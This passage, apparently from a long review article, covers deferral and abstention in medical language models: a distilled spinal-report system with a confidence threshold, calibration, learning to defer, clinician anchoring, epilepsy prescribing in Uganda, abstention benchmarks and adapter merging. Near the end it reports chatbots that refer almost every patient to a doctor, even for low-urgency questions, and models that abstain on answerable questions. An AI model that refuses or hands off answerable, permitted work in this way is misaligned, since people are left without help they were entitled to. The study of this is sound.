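The data are radiology reports on lower-back MRI scans from a group of patients in Oxford. For each report, the model has to decide whether each of three types of stenosis, a narrowing that can press on nerves, is present at each of six levels of the spine, which makes 18 yes-or-no questions. The dataset has 1,800 questions, so it covers only about 100 reports. The right answer is "no" for about 95% of the questions. Strong and colleagues used 30% of the data to train the adapter, 20% to train a separate classifier, 20% for validation and 30%, or 540 questions, for testing. They describe the split only as random. If they split individual questions rather than whole reports, the test included reports the model had already seen in training, which would make the test easier than reading a new patient's report.

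To protect patient data and avoid expensive hardware, the researchers trained a small open model with 13 billion weights to imitate a large one with 70 billion. Both belong to Tulu V2, a family of general models built on Llama 2.

The large model wrote the training examples. It was prompted to act as an expert spinal surgeon advising novices, and to give the best reason for stenosis, the best reason against it, a conclusion and a probability. A program rejected responses that weren't in English, gave several probabilities or reached no firm answer. It also rejected conclusions that disagreed with the known label, unless the large model had already got the same question wrong ten times. The small model therefore learned mostly from explanations that ended in the right answer, even on questions where the large model needed several attempts.

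The adapter changes all the attention and feed-forward matrices, with a rank of 128, an $\alpha$ of 16 and a learning rate of 0.0002. Training took at most six hours on one consumer graphics card. The small model has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so an adapter of this rank has about 500 million weights, nearly 4% of the model, compared with 0.03% in the MedSafetyBench run. The tests covered only stenosis, so they can't show whether the model forgot anything else. The low $\alpha$ is one reason to check, since Shuttleworth and colleagues found more forgetting with $\alpha$ fixed at 8 than with $\alpha$ at twice the rank.

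In one example of the finished guidance, the reason for stenosis is that the report describes a narrowed opening at the base of the spine, with pressure on a nerve. The reason against is that the report doesn't use the word "stenosis" for that level of the spine. The model rates stenosis as possible, with a probability of 60%. In a sample report with the same finding, the narrowing is caused by a tumour. The guidance doesn't mention the tumour, so a clinician would still need to read the report.

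### The deferral rule

The system can get the probability of stenosis, $p$, in three ways. The written probability is the number at the end of the guidance. For the internal probability, the system averages the vectors in the model's last layer over all the tokens of the response, and a small neural network (the separate classifier) turns the average into a probability. The combined probability is the mean of the two.

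Confidence depends on how far $p$ is from an even chance:

$$c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

A probability of 60% gives a confidence $c$ of 0.2, and a probability of 3% gives 0.94. The hospital chooses a threshold $\tau$. The system answers by itself if $c \ge \tau$; otherwise, it defers the case and attaches the guidance.

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 reports through a model that gets 100 of them wrong. The hospital sets $\tau$ so that 200 reports, including 70 of the 100 errors, go to a clinician. The model makes 30 errors on the other 800, so its accuracy on the reports it keeps is 96.25%, compared with 90% on all 1,000. If the clinician gets 2% of the 200 deferred reports wrong, that adds 4 errors, for a total of 34.

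Deferring 200 reports at random would remove about 20 of the model's errors and leave a total of 84. So having a clinician read 200 random reports prevents 16 errors, and choosing the reports by confidence score instead prevents another 50.

The model would have got 35% of the deferred reports wrong (70 of 200), so the benefit of deferral also depends on the clinician, who must do better than that on the same reports for total errors to fall. More generally, deferral "does not remove error but relocates it", according to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical models that read images.

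The clinician also spends time on 130 reports that the model would have got right. Yang and Wu warn that inappropriate deferral can delay care and add to clinicians' workload. They also note that no clinically validated label exists for when deferral is appropriate, so studies usually count errors instead.

### Accuracy before and after tuning

| Model | Probability used | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calibration error | Area under accuracy–rejection curve |
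|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, no adapter | Written | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.897 |
| 13B, no adapter | Internal | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.995 |
| 13B, no adapter | Combined | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.993 |
| 70B, no adapter | Written | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.974 |
| 70B, no adapter | Internal | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.997 |
| 70B, no adapter | Combined | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.997 |
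| 13B with adapter | Written | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.988 |
| 13B with adapter | Internal | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.997 |
| 13B with adapter | Combined | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.997 |

Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. The figures here appear to be averages of the scores for "yes" and for "no", because a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.85 would otherwise give an F1 of 0.71.

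On that reading, an estimated 23 of the roughly 27 true cases in the test were identified correctly in the small model's written answers without the adapter, but there were also about 77 false alarms. Accuracy was about 85%, worse than the 95% from answering "no" every time. With the adapter, false alarms in the written answers fell to about 3 and accuracy rose to about 98%, but only about 19 true cases were identified. Using the combined probability raised that to about 22, with at most one false alarm.

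The small model with the adapter slightly outperformed the large model that had taught it, probably because the program had filtered out most of the teacher's mistakes. It took about 8% of the large model's time per response and used a fifth of the memory. The adapter also cut the small model's unusable responses from 29 for every 100 usable ones to about 2 for every 10,000.

The last column of the table summarises accuracy at different deferral rates. To calculate it, Strong and colleagues ranked the $N$ test questions by confidence and deferred them one at a time, least confident first. With $A_k$ for the accuracy on the remaining questions after $k$ deferrals, the area under the curve is roughly

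$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} A_k$$

This average gives as much weight to deferring 90% of cases as to deferring 5%, so a hospital can't use it to tell how accurate the system would be at the deferral rate the hospital can manage. At rates below 5%, the best method used the internal probability to choose which cases to defer and the combined probability to answer the rest. Its advantage over using the internal probability for both was statistically significant only by a lenient standard ($p < 0.1$).

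### Calibration when most answers are "no"

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens: of all the questions to which it gives 20%, a fifth should turn out to be "yes". The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups the answers into bins by probability and averages the gaps between the stated and actual rates:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{stated}_b - \text{actual}_b\,\big|$$

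The error weights each bin by $n_b$, the number of answers in it, so it hides failures on rare conditions. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 513 of the 540 test questions, but its probabilities for the other 27 are 40 percentage points too low. The error is only $27/540 \times 0.4 = 0.02$, which looks excellent even if those 27 are the patients with stenosis. A model that gave 5% for every question would also score close to zero, but it would be useless. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025), a later version of the work, proposes an Imbalanced Expected Calibration Error to address this problem.

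The adapter didn't improve the calibration of the written probabilities, whose error was 0.26 before training and 0.27 after. The adapted model is right about 98% of the time, so it can't be overconfident by 27 points and must be underconfident. For example, it might write 30% in cases where almost no patient has stenosis.

This matters less for deferral itself. If the model writes 30% for easy cases and 45% for hard ones, deferring the cases closest to 50% still picks out the hard ones. But a clinician who reads "60%" in the guidance may take it literally, and a hospital can't treat such numbers as error rates when it chooses $\tau$. Regulators and professional bodies now expect developers to describe calibrated uncertainty and deferral behaviour case by case, according to *OmniMed-Jev*, although reviews of clinical language models find that few studies report uncertainty at all.

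### What the adapter and the threshold each contribute

Most of the improvement in deferral came without the adapter. Using the untuned small model's internal probability instead of its written one raised the area under the curve from 0.897 to 0.995, and adding the adapter raised it to 0.997. The classifier that produces the internal probability is a separate network trained on only 360 labelled questions. A hospital that uses a commercial model usually can't build such a classifier because it has no access to the model's internal vectors.

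The adapter contributed more to the text, making the written answers far more accurate and the format reliable. This matters because a clinician can't use guidance that breaks off or contradicts itself. The evidence that it also improved the reasons for and against is indirect, since the scores measure only the conclusions.

The deferral decision comes entirely from the threshold. The prompt rules out a probability of exactly 50% and requires a definite answer even when the report doesn't contain one, so the small model was trained only on examples with definite answers. Without the threshold, it would answer all 1,000 reports in the worked example. Because the rule is in ordinary code, the hospital can change $\tau$ without retraining, and the model can't override it. But a threshold can't catch errors the model makes with high confidence, so its usefulness depends on the model having lower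 confidence in answers that are likely to be wrong.

### Learning when to defer

A threshold also ignores how good the clinician is. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of being right about a faint fracture and the only doctor on duty has a 60% chance. A rule that defers everything below 80% would send the case to the less accurate reader. Learning to defer avoids this by training the rule on the past answers of both. With $h$ for the model's answer, $m$ for the doctor's, $y$ for the truth and $\kappa$ for the cost of the doctor's time, the cost of one case is

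$$\text{cost} = \begin{cases} \mathbf{1}[h \neq y] & \text{if the model answers} \\ \mathbf{1}[m \neq y] + \kappa & \text{if the doctor answers} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training looks for the rule with the lowest average cost. Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, describe how this grew out of older classifiers that simply rejected cases they were unsure about. Madras and colleagues added the human's performance in 2018, and later researchers trained the classifier and the deferral rule together.

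Two readers can perform better together than either does alone if a learned rule decides which cases the first passes to the second. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small model called ClinicalBERT classified treatment outcomes in hospital records and passed some cases to GPT-5-nano. ClinicalBERT had an F1 score of 0.887 alone, GPT-5-nano had 0.967, and the two together had 0.980 with 16.8% of cases passed on. The training data was easy to collect because the second reader was a model rather than a clinician. To train a rule for deferring to clinicians, a hospital would need cases that both its model and its clinicians had already answered.

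Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, found that learned rules can also fail badly. They trained image classifiers, without adapters, to detect glaucoma in about 100,000 photographs of the eye, 3% of which showed the disease. Two methods learned when to defer, and five applied a threshold to an estimate of uncertainty. With the learned methods, accuracy on the images that were not deferred rose at first, then began to fall when about 15% of images were deferred with one method and about 40% with the other. One of these methods had learned a shortcut, deferring mostly images with glaucoma whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When they added visual noise to the photographs, the same method tended to defer images it would have classified correctly.

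Three of the five threshold methods worked as intended on the ordinary photographs, although they were overconfident and a tiny change in the threshold could make them defer every case. This result favours a simple rule like the one in the spinal system. But the learned methods in this comparison had a fixed penalty for each deferral and no data on how real doctors would perform, so they couldn't use the main advantage of learning to defer. On photographs from a different camera, no method classified well enough for deferral to be worth testing.

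### Whether guidance anchors the clinician

People tend to stick with the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) argue that doctors may over-trust the answers a deferral system gives and that they get no help with the hard cases it defers. They propose learning to guide, in which the machine describes what matters in every case and the doctor makes every decision. They train a second model to predict how useful a piece of guidance will be, then use its predictions to fine-tune the model that writes the guidance.

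Strong and colleagues reply that this leaves doctors reading every case, with the same fatigue and lack of time that deferral is meant to relieve. Their own system does help with the hard cases, but it gives the clinician a conclusion and a probability, so it risks anchoring them on the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong.

Twenty people answered the 30 test questions with the model's least confident predictions. They needed a briefing on the vertebrae and on what stenosis is, so they evidently weren't spinal specialists. Each person answered first and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's, after which they could change it. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model. They were also more likely to change their answers when the model was right than when it was wrong, which is evidence that they didn't trust it blindly.

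This procedure protects against anchoring because people commit to a view before they see the model's. A hospital that shows the guidance first might get worse results. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the written reasons. Just learning that the model disagreed might have led some people to reread the report and correct a mistake.

#### Deferring without guidance

Clinicians behave differently when a model defers without guidance than when they have no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, an online survey of 259 clinicians who treat patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician reviewed nine real cases and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, one group saw all the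 model's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones.

The table shows the results for the predictions that the system would withhold, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
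| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The last two columns show shares of the patients who didn't need the treatment and of those who did. Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. The overall gap between 62% and 55% wasn't statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatment was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may read a deferral as a sign that the condition is absent, although everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may draw attention to the other conditions. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference.

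The spinal system could have the same problem. It asks 18 questions about each report, so a clinician might receive one with 17 answers filled in and one left open. The study also suggests that the 2% error rate in the worked example is optimistic for hard cases. The clinicians got 38% of these decisions wrong without any AI. At that rate, the 200 deferred reports would produce 76 errors, more than the 70 the model would have made. Treating respiratory failure is a different task from reading a report, but a hospital should measure its clinicians' error rate on deferred cases rather than assume they will be nearly perfect.

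#### Arguments on both sides

Guidance that argues both for and against a diagnosis might limit anchoring. The newest version of learning to guide, from *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026), does this without fine-tuning. A classifier flags possible findings on chest X-rays, then MedGemma 27B writes two or three sentences for and against each one. With these arguments, F1 rose from 47.1 to 50.8 for one simulated doctor and from 42.3 to 48.9 for another.

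Both "doctors" were language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B, so the experiment can't show whether human doctors anchor less. The flagging step also missed 43% of the true findings, and the simulated doctors could not add them back. The researchers had limited these misses to 45%, a level they chose because small changes to it barely affected the miss rate. A much stricter limit cut the misses to about 9% during calibration, but the system then flagged nearly 12 of the 14 possible findings on an average X-ray.

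### Choosing when to show guidance

Strong and Noble later worked on a system that decides case by case whether guidance will help. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), a learned rule chooses whether to let the AI answer, send the case to a doctor, or send it to a doctor with the AI's prediction as guidance. The main test used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The study used no language model or adapter, and the guidance consisted of probabilities instead of written reasons.

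The AI alone was right on 92.0% of the findings, the radiologists alone on 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. When the system could choose among all three, it reached 97.5% and sent 38.2% of cases to a radiologist. When it could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist, it scored 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. Sun and colleagues think the two-option version overfitted the small dataset.

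The 97.5% is the best result from 40 combinations of rule and input. One of the rules that reached it received only the name of the finding, such as "fracture" or "enlarged heart", and nothing from the patient's X-ray. It could therefore make only one choice for each of the 14 findings. It had learned which reader is usually best at each finding, which a 14-row table could also record, but it could not identify difficult patients.

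Different radiologists had also read different images, so the researchers pooled their answers and treated them as one expert's, which hides the differences between strong and weak readers. They repeated the experiment on two larger datasets and reached 98.8% and 96.9%, compared with 95.0% and 95.3% for the two-option version. Those datasets contain no readings with AI help, so the researchers simulated these readings by randomly flipping correct answers at rates chosen to resemble the first dataset. A simulated reader can't become anchored, so only the 324 X-rays provide evidence about how guidance affects real doctors.

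## Epilepsy treatment and exam questions: whether models defer on the right cases

Deferral helps only if a system hands over most of the cases it would get wrong, so a deferral rate means little without the share of errors caught. By that standard, a system for epilepsy treatment in Uganda appears to do well, and most of the language models tested on medical exam questions do badly, though neither result involves an adapter.

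### Epilepsy clinics in Uganda

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, used clinic notes on 699 patients, nearly all children, in two groups from Ugandan referral centres. For each of a patient's first three visits, a language model reads the notes up to the moment of prescribing, along with any earlier prescriptions. It suggests three drug combinations from a list of ten drugs, in order of preference. A suggestion counts as right if it contains exactly the drugs the treating doctor prescribed, whatever the dose.

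The system uses gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI. The model's weights stay frozen, and the system learns a prompt instead. One copy of the model suggests treatments, a second compares them with the doctor's prescription and drafts a lesson, and a third adds a lesson to the prompt only if at least two visits support it. One learned rule is not to step up treatment after a single seizure brought on by fever. In the version with the best results, the third copy instead writes up to about five specialist prompts, each to pick out one kind of information from the notes. The system learned from 150 visits by 50 patients from the first group, Cohort A, with 20 more patients for validation.

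The unadapted model's mistakes came mostly from a mismatch with local practice rather than from missing medical knowledge. Neurologists who reviewed them found that the model recommended drugs that are hard to get in Uganda and underused those on the national formulary. On first visits in Cohort A, the doctor's choice was among the model's three suggestions 37% of the time with a basic prompt, 66% with a prompt clinicians helped write, and 77% with the learned specialists. MedGemma 27B with the basic prompt did better than gpt-oss-120b with the basic prompt, but worse than gpt-oss-120b with the specialists. Rajesh and colleagues didn't try the learned prompts on MedGemma.

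### How the system decides to defer

Each round of learning leaves a slightly different prompt. The system keeps the five that did best on the validation patients, gets three suggestions from each, and scores every drug combination $y$:

$$\text{score}(y) = w_1 v_1(y) + w_2 v_2(y) + \dots + w_5 v_5(y)$$

The weight $w_k$ is larger for prompts that did better in validation, and the five weights add up to one. The points $v_k(y)$ depend on the rank of $y$ in prompt $k$'s list: 0.85 for first place, 0.11 for second, 0.04 for third and zero if it is absent. These values are roughly how often a correct suggestion appeared in each place during training. If the same drugs appear on a list more than once, their points add up. The combination with the highest score becomes the recommendation, and its score serves as the confidence. As in the spinal system, a threshold outside the model determines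 which cases go to a specialist.

Suppose the five prompts have equal weight. Carbamazepine ranks first under four of them and second, behind valproate, under the fifth. It scores $4 \times 0.2 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.11 = 0.702$, so a clinic with a threshold of 0.85 would send the child to a specialist.

Even if carbamazepine comes first in the lists from all five prompts, it scores only 0.85. Under this formula, a higher score is possible only if some lists repeat drugs, perhaps at different doses. The most confident cases therefore seem to be those in which the model lists hardly any other drugs.

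### Results at each deferral rate

The table shows how often the top suggestion matched the doctor's prescription on the visits that the system kept.

| Visits kept | Deferred, Cohort A | Match, Cohort A | Deferred, Cohort B | Match, Cohort B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at least 0.95 | 86% | 97% | 82% | 99% |
| Most confident quarter | 75% | 96% | 75% | 99% |
| Confidence at least 0.90 | 67% | 94% | 60% | 96% |
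| Most confident half | 50% | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Confidence at least 0.85 | 44% | 86% | 44% | 92% |
| All | 0% | 70% | 0% | 75% |

In Cohort A, the model's top suggestion differs from the prescription on 30 of every 100 visits. Deferring the less confident half of visits catches 25 of those 30, or 83%. The same rule catches 90% of the mismatches in Cohort B, even though the prompts were not trained on that cohort. Both rates are much better than the 50% expected from deferring half the visits at random. However, the top suggestion matches the prescription on about half of the deferred visits. The study's abstract gives only the Cohort B figures, 95% and 99%.

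These numbers probably make the system look more useful than it is, because most follow-up visits are easy to predict. Doctors left the drugs unchanged at 85.1% of second and third visits in Cohort A and 76.6% in Cohort B. In Cohort A, repeating the last prescription would match the doctor's choice about as often as the system's three suggestions include it (the study gives figures between 82% and 90%). When the doctor did change the drugs, the three suggestions included the new combination only 39.0% of the time in Cohort A and 55.6% in Cohort B.

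Rajesh and colleagues don't report the deferral results separately for visits where treatment changed, so the 99% could consist largely of children whose doctors left their treatment unchanged. Children whose drugs have stopped working most need a specialist, and the worst error would be for the model to confidently recommend continuing those drugs.

They also chose the cut-offs on the test data, and they say the score is not yet ready to use as a deferral rule. In the abstract they mention handling the confident cases automatically, but in the responsible-use statement they call for a clinician to oversee every recommendation.

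#### Comparison with clinicians

The study scores the system against the doctor's prescription, so it can't show whether the system prescribes better or worse than doctors do. The closest it comes to a comparison is a review in which two paediatric neurologists judged the model's suggestions for 60 visits by 20 patients. For this review, the model used the prompt that clinicians had helped to write, before any automatic learning. The researchers had picked 13 of the 20 patients because the model got them wrong, yet the neurologists accepted its suggestions in 104 of 120 judgments. They could see the model's reasoning and the actual prescription, which may have influenced them, but many of the mismatches seem to have been reasonable alternatives.

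Some deferrals therefore send a specialist a case that the model had handled acceptably. Conversely, a confident answer that matches the prescription may only reproduce a choice that depended on what the family could afford.

### What an adapter would have to learn

The Ugandan data pair notes with prescriptions, and no visit is labeled "refer to a specialist". A LoRA adapter trained on these pairs would learn to prescribe for every child, including those whose notes don't support a decision. A developer would have to create referral labels to teach deferral.

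One way to create deferral examples is to train an adapter on some patients, run it on others, and label the visits it gets wrong as deferrals. If the adapter matched the doctor's choice in 70% of 150 visits, this would give only about 45 examples. In some of them, the model's choice would be fine and the doctor's unusual. The labels would also go out of date, because further training changes which visits the model gets wrong.

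Here too, it may be easier to keep the decision to defer outside the weights. A developer could train several adapters, or save one at several points in training, and have the system defer when their answers differ, much as the Ugandan system does with its five prompts. Rajesh and colleagues avoided weight updates partly because retraining and auditing a model takes work. A neurologist can read and delete a rule about fever in a prompt, but not one that an adapter has learned.

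### Exam questions with a missing fact

The epilepsy system never has to identify for itself when it lacks the knowledge to answer. *Knowing When to Abstain* tests whether ordinary models can do this, without training any adapters. Its benchmark, MedAbstain, uses about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for doctors.

Each question comes in four versions. Suppose a question describes a man with sudden chest pain and a particular pattern in three leads of his heart tracing, and asks which artery is blocked. The original version lists the usual answers, and the second adds "abstain". The other two repeat these versions after GPT-4.1-mini has removed the most important fact, here the tracing. A good model should name the artery when it has the tracing and abstain when it doesn't.

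#### Conformal prediction

The study also measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. The researchers set aside 30% of the questions, for which they know the answers, to find a cut-off $t$. The set for a new question $x$ then contains every option to which the model gives at least that probability:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : f_y(x) \ge t\,\}, \qquad P(\text{correct answer} \in C(x)) \ge 0.9$$

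Suppose the model gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.15 on 90% of the held-out questions, so $t = 0.15$. With the tracing, it gives the right coronary artery 0.90, and the set contains only that artery. Without the tracing, it gives the four arteries 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the set contains the first three. A hospital could let the model answer when the set has one member and call a doctor when it has more.

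The 90% guarantee holds on average over questions like the ones set aside. It doesn't mean that 90% of sets with one answer are right, and a model can meet it by listing every option. GPT-4o came close to this on AMBOSS with a step-by-step prompt. Its sets averaged 5.71 options, apparently all of them, although its top answer was right 67% of the time. OpenAI's interface gives probabilities only for the most likely tokens, which may explain why the sets were so large.

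#### How often the models abstained

Qwen2.5-14B's results support the study's preference for an explicit abstain option over larger models and elaborate prompts. Without the option, the model had to guess on the incomplete MedQA questions and got 52% of them wrong. With it, the model abstained 21.4% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised that only to 23.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter version abstained more than twice as often. Part of the option's advantage is built in, because a model can't choose "abstain" when it isn't listed.

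The table gives MedQA results with a plain prompt. The last column is calculated from the published rates and excludes questions on which the model abstained.

| Model | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, fact missing | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy on answers given, with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.2% | 12.4% | 40.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.4% | 26.5% | 45.0% | 46.4% |
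| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 48.9% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.1% | 21.4% | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.6% | 1.0% | 52.6% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 82.1% | 80.0% |

Only Qwen2.5-7B became noticeably more accurate on the questions it answered, and it abstained on 38% of the complete questions. If its other answers stayed the same, those abstentions covered about 48% of its errors, which is not much better than the 38% expected from abstaining at random. MedGemma, the only medical model in the table, almost never abstained.

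The models did worse in the study's check against human judgment than its summary suggests. Annotators judged that abstaining was right for 38 of 49 questions with a missing fact. The Qwen models abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11. The study reports this as a precision of 71% and a recall of 13%, and infers that the models rarely abstain without need. But abstaining was right for 78% of the questions, so abstaining at random would have an expected precision of 78%. The result therefore gives no evidence that the models chose the right questions to abstain on, though seven abstentions are too few to prove that they chose badly.

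Other work also suggests that model size and prompt wording don't solve the problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers general questions, found that model size had almost no effect on average abstention. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model's abstention rate on medical exam questions fell from 6.6% to 5.9% when researchers raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer from one point to five.

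### Raters that never abstain and chatbots that nearly always refer

A model can be about as good as a doctor at a task and still give no warning when it is wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and nine language models to mark answers to German medical questions as correct or incorrect, or to abstain. Gemini 3 Flash came closest to the physicians. Its chance-corrected agreement with their consensus was 0.694, compared with 0.709 for a typical physician's agreement with the other nine. GPT-5.4 Mini came next at 0.616.

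Neither model abstained once in 19,000 ratings. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini disagreed with the consensus on about 12% of the answers to the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, and nothing in its output flagged those answers for review.

The two models that abstained most, Gemma 3 4B (6.4% of answers) and Qwen3-4B (4.2%), agreed least with the physicians. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest. The instructions may partly explain the models' confidence, since they told each model it was a medical expert and allowed it to abstain only if it lacked the expertise to judge. Philipp and colleagues point out that the abstention rate alone can't show whether deferral would catch likely errors.

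Chatbots that talk to patients show the opposite pattern. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Of the 908 replies, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, at least if symptoms got worse. Yet a doctor and a psychologist had judged 77 of the questions low urgency, meaning online advice was enough to begin with.

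In the published counts, plain referral advice poorly separates high-urgency patients from low-urgency ones. Only 27 of GPT-4o's replies stopped short of telling the patient outright to see a doctor, and two of those went to high-urgency patients, so at least 52 of the 77 low-urgency patients got an outright referral. GPT-4o's urgent referrals were more selective, with only two of 23 going to low-urgency patients, but at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency patients didn't get one.

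All four chatbots gave stronger advice for more urgent questions, so the wording partly reflects urgency. Reis and colleagues didn't check whether the medical advice was accurate, so a reply that recommends a harmful dose and then an appointment would still count as a referral.

### Examples to defer and examples to answer

A developer who trains a deferral adapter should probably pair each case the model should defer with a similar one it should answer. If every training example about warfarin refers the patient to the clinic, the easiest rule for the model to learn is to defer whenever the word "warfarin" appears. A man taking warfarin who has new bruises should go to the clinic, but one who asks why the clinic keeps testing his blood should get an answer. These studies didn't test this recommendation, since none of them trained a medical model both with and without such pairs.

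MedAbstain suggests an easy way to make paired training examples. The complete question keeps its answer, and the version without the key fact is labeled as a deferral. A clinician would still have to check the labels, because the annotators thought 11 of the 49 altered questions could be answered safely.

In the benchmark's experiments, Qwen3-8B abstained on 7.6% of complete MedQA questions and 13.2% of incomplete ones. With four worked examples in the prompt, it abstained on 6.1% and 28.9%. The model may have copied the rate of abstention in its examples rather than become better at judging when to abstain. None of the examples shown with complete questions included an abstention, while about a quarter of the pool used for incomplete questions did. A fair test would use the same mixed examples for both kinds of question.

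Another prompting experiment gives more direct evidence of blanket abstention. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) added an unanswerable example to a prompt that already contained answerable ones. Across 13 models, this caused 272 new abstentions on questions that the reports did answer. The models' earlier answers to those questions had scored 0.70 on average, against 0.75 for the questions they still answered, a difference that could easily be chance. The added example therefore mostly removed good answers, and including some answerable examples may not be enough to prevent this, at least in a prompt.

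Training might work better because it can use many more pairs that differ in only one fact. The closest design is in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026), which trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model. Its questions require several pieces of evidence, and training contrasts answering with abstaining at neighbouring levels of evidence. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which used full fine-tuning, included about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions to avoid biasing the model towards either response. The model learns to decline the unanswerable questions and then identify what is missing, which would also help a clinician taking over a case.

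Training on equal numbers of cases to answer and cases to defer doesn't match a clinic where one case in twenty needs a doctor, so a hospital would still have to measure deferrals and errors on its usual mix of patients. It would also have to repeat the test for each kind of case. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning carries over poorly to other subjects, so an adapter that defers well on epilepsy notes may still recommend a dose to a patient on warfarin when it should defer.

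## Merging a medical knowledge adapter with an instruction adapter

A hospital could train one adapter for medical knowledge and another for behavior, then merge them. It could later revise its rules on refusal or deferral without repeating the medical training. So far, adapters trained together have worked better than adapters trained separately and then merged. In the main medical study of merging, the merged model did about as well on exams as the instruction adapter alone, but its written answers were very different.

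### A clinical adapter with a task adapter on top

In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of LLaMA for the Clinical Domain*, Gema, Minervini and colleagues (2024) built two LoRA adapters in two steps. They first trained a clinical adapter for the original LLaMA, a general model with 7 billion weights, to predict the next token in 2.65 million hospital notes. The adapter had only 8.4 million weights but predicted unseen notes almost as well as a fully fine-tuned LLaMA. Training it took 22 hours on one graphics processor, while full fine-tuning took 49 hours on four.

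They then added a task adapter and trained it to predict five things from a patient's notes: death in hospital, length of stay, prolonged ventilation, diagnoses and procedures. The scores below are averages over the five tasks. They measure how often the model ranks a patient with a given outcome above one without it, so random guessing would score 50.

| What they trained on the five tasks, besides the output layer | Clinical adapter present | Average score |
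|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 58.61 |
| A new adapter | No | 71.62 |
| Nothing | Yes, frozen | 57.65 |
| The task adapter | Yes, frozen | 57.90 |
| The clinical adapter | Yes | 75.13 |
| Both adapters | Yes | 76.07 |

Most of the benefit came from starting with an adapter already trained on clinical notes, which scored 3.5 points higher than a new one. The second adapter added 0.9 points. It raised scores for ventilation, death and length of stay but slightly lowered them for diagnoses and procedures. When Gema and colleagues repeated the experiment on PMC-LLaMA, a version already trained on biomedical papers, the pair scored 72.58 and a single new adapter scored 72.70.

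The pairing failed when the clinical adapter stayed frozen, which is the arrangement a hospital would want if it hoped to keep knowledge and behaviour separate. Gema and colleagues attribute the low scores to too few trainable weights. That explains the run that trained only an output layer, but not the score of 57.90 with a task adapter, because a new adapter on plain LLaMA reached 71.62. The task adapter may not have trained properly in that run. In the successful version, the clinical adapter kept training alongside the task adapter, so this experiment doesn't show that a developer can train the two separately.

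### Adding updates and averaging factors

Merging starts with two finished adapters. Each LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by adding a product, $BA$, and the developer combines the two products with chosen weights:

$$\Delta W = w_1 B_1A_1 + w_2 B_2A_2$$

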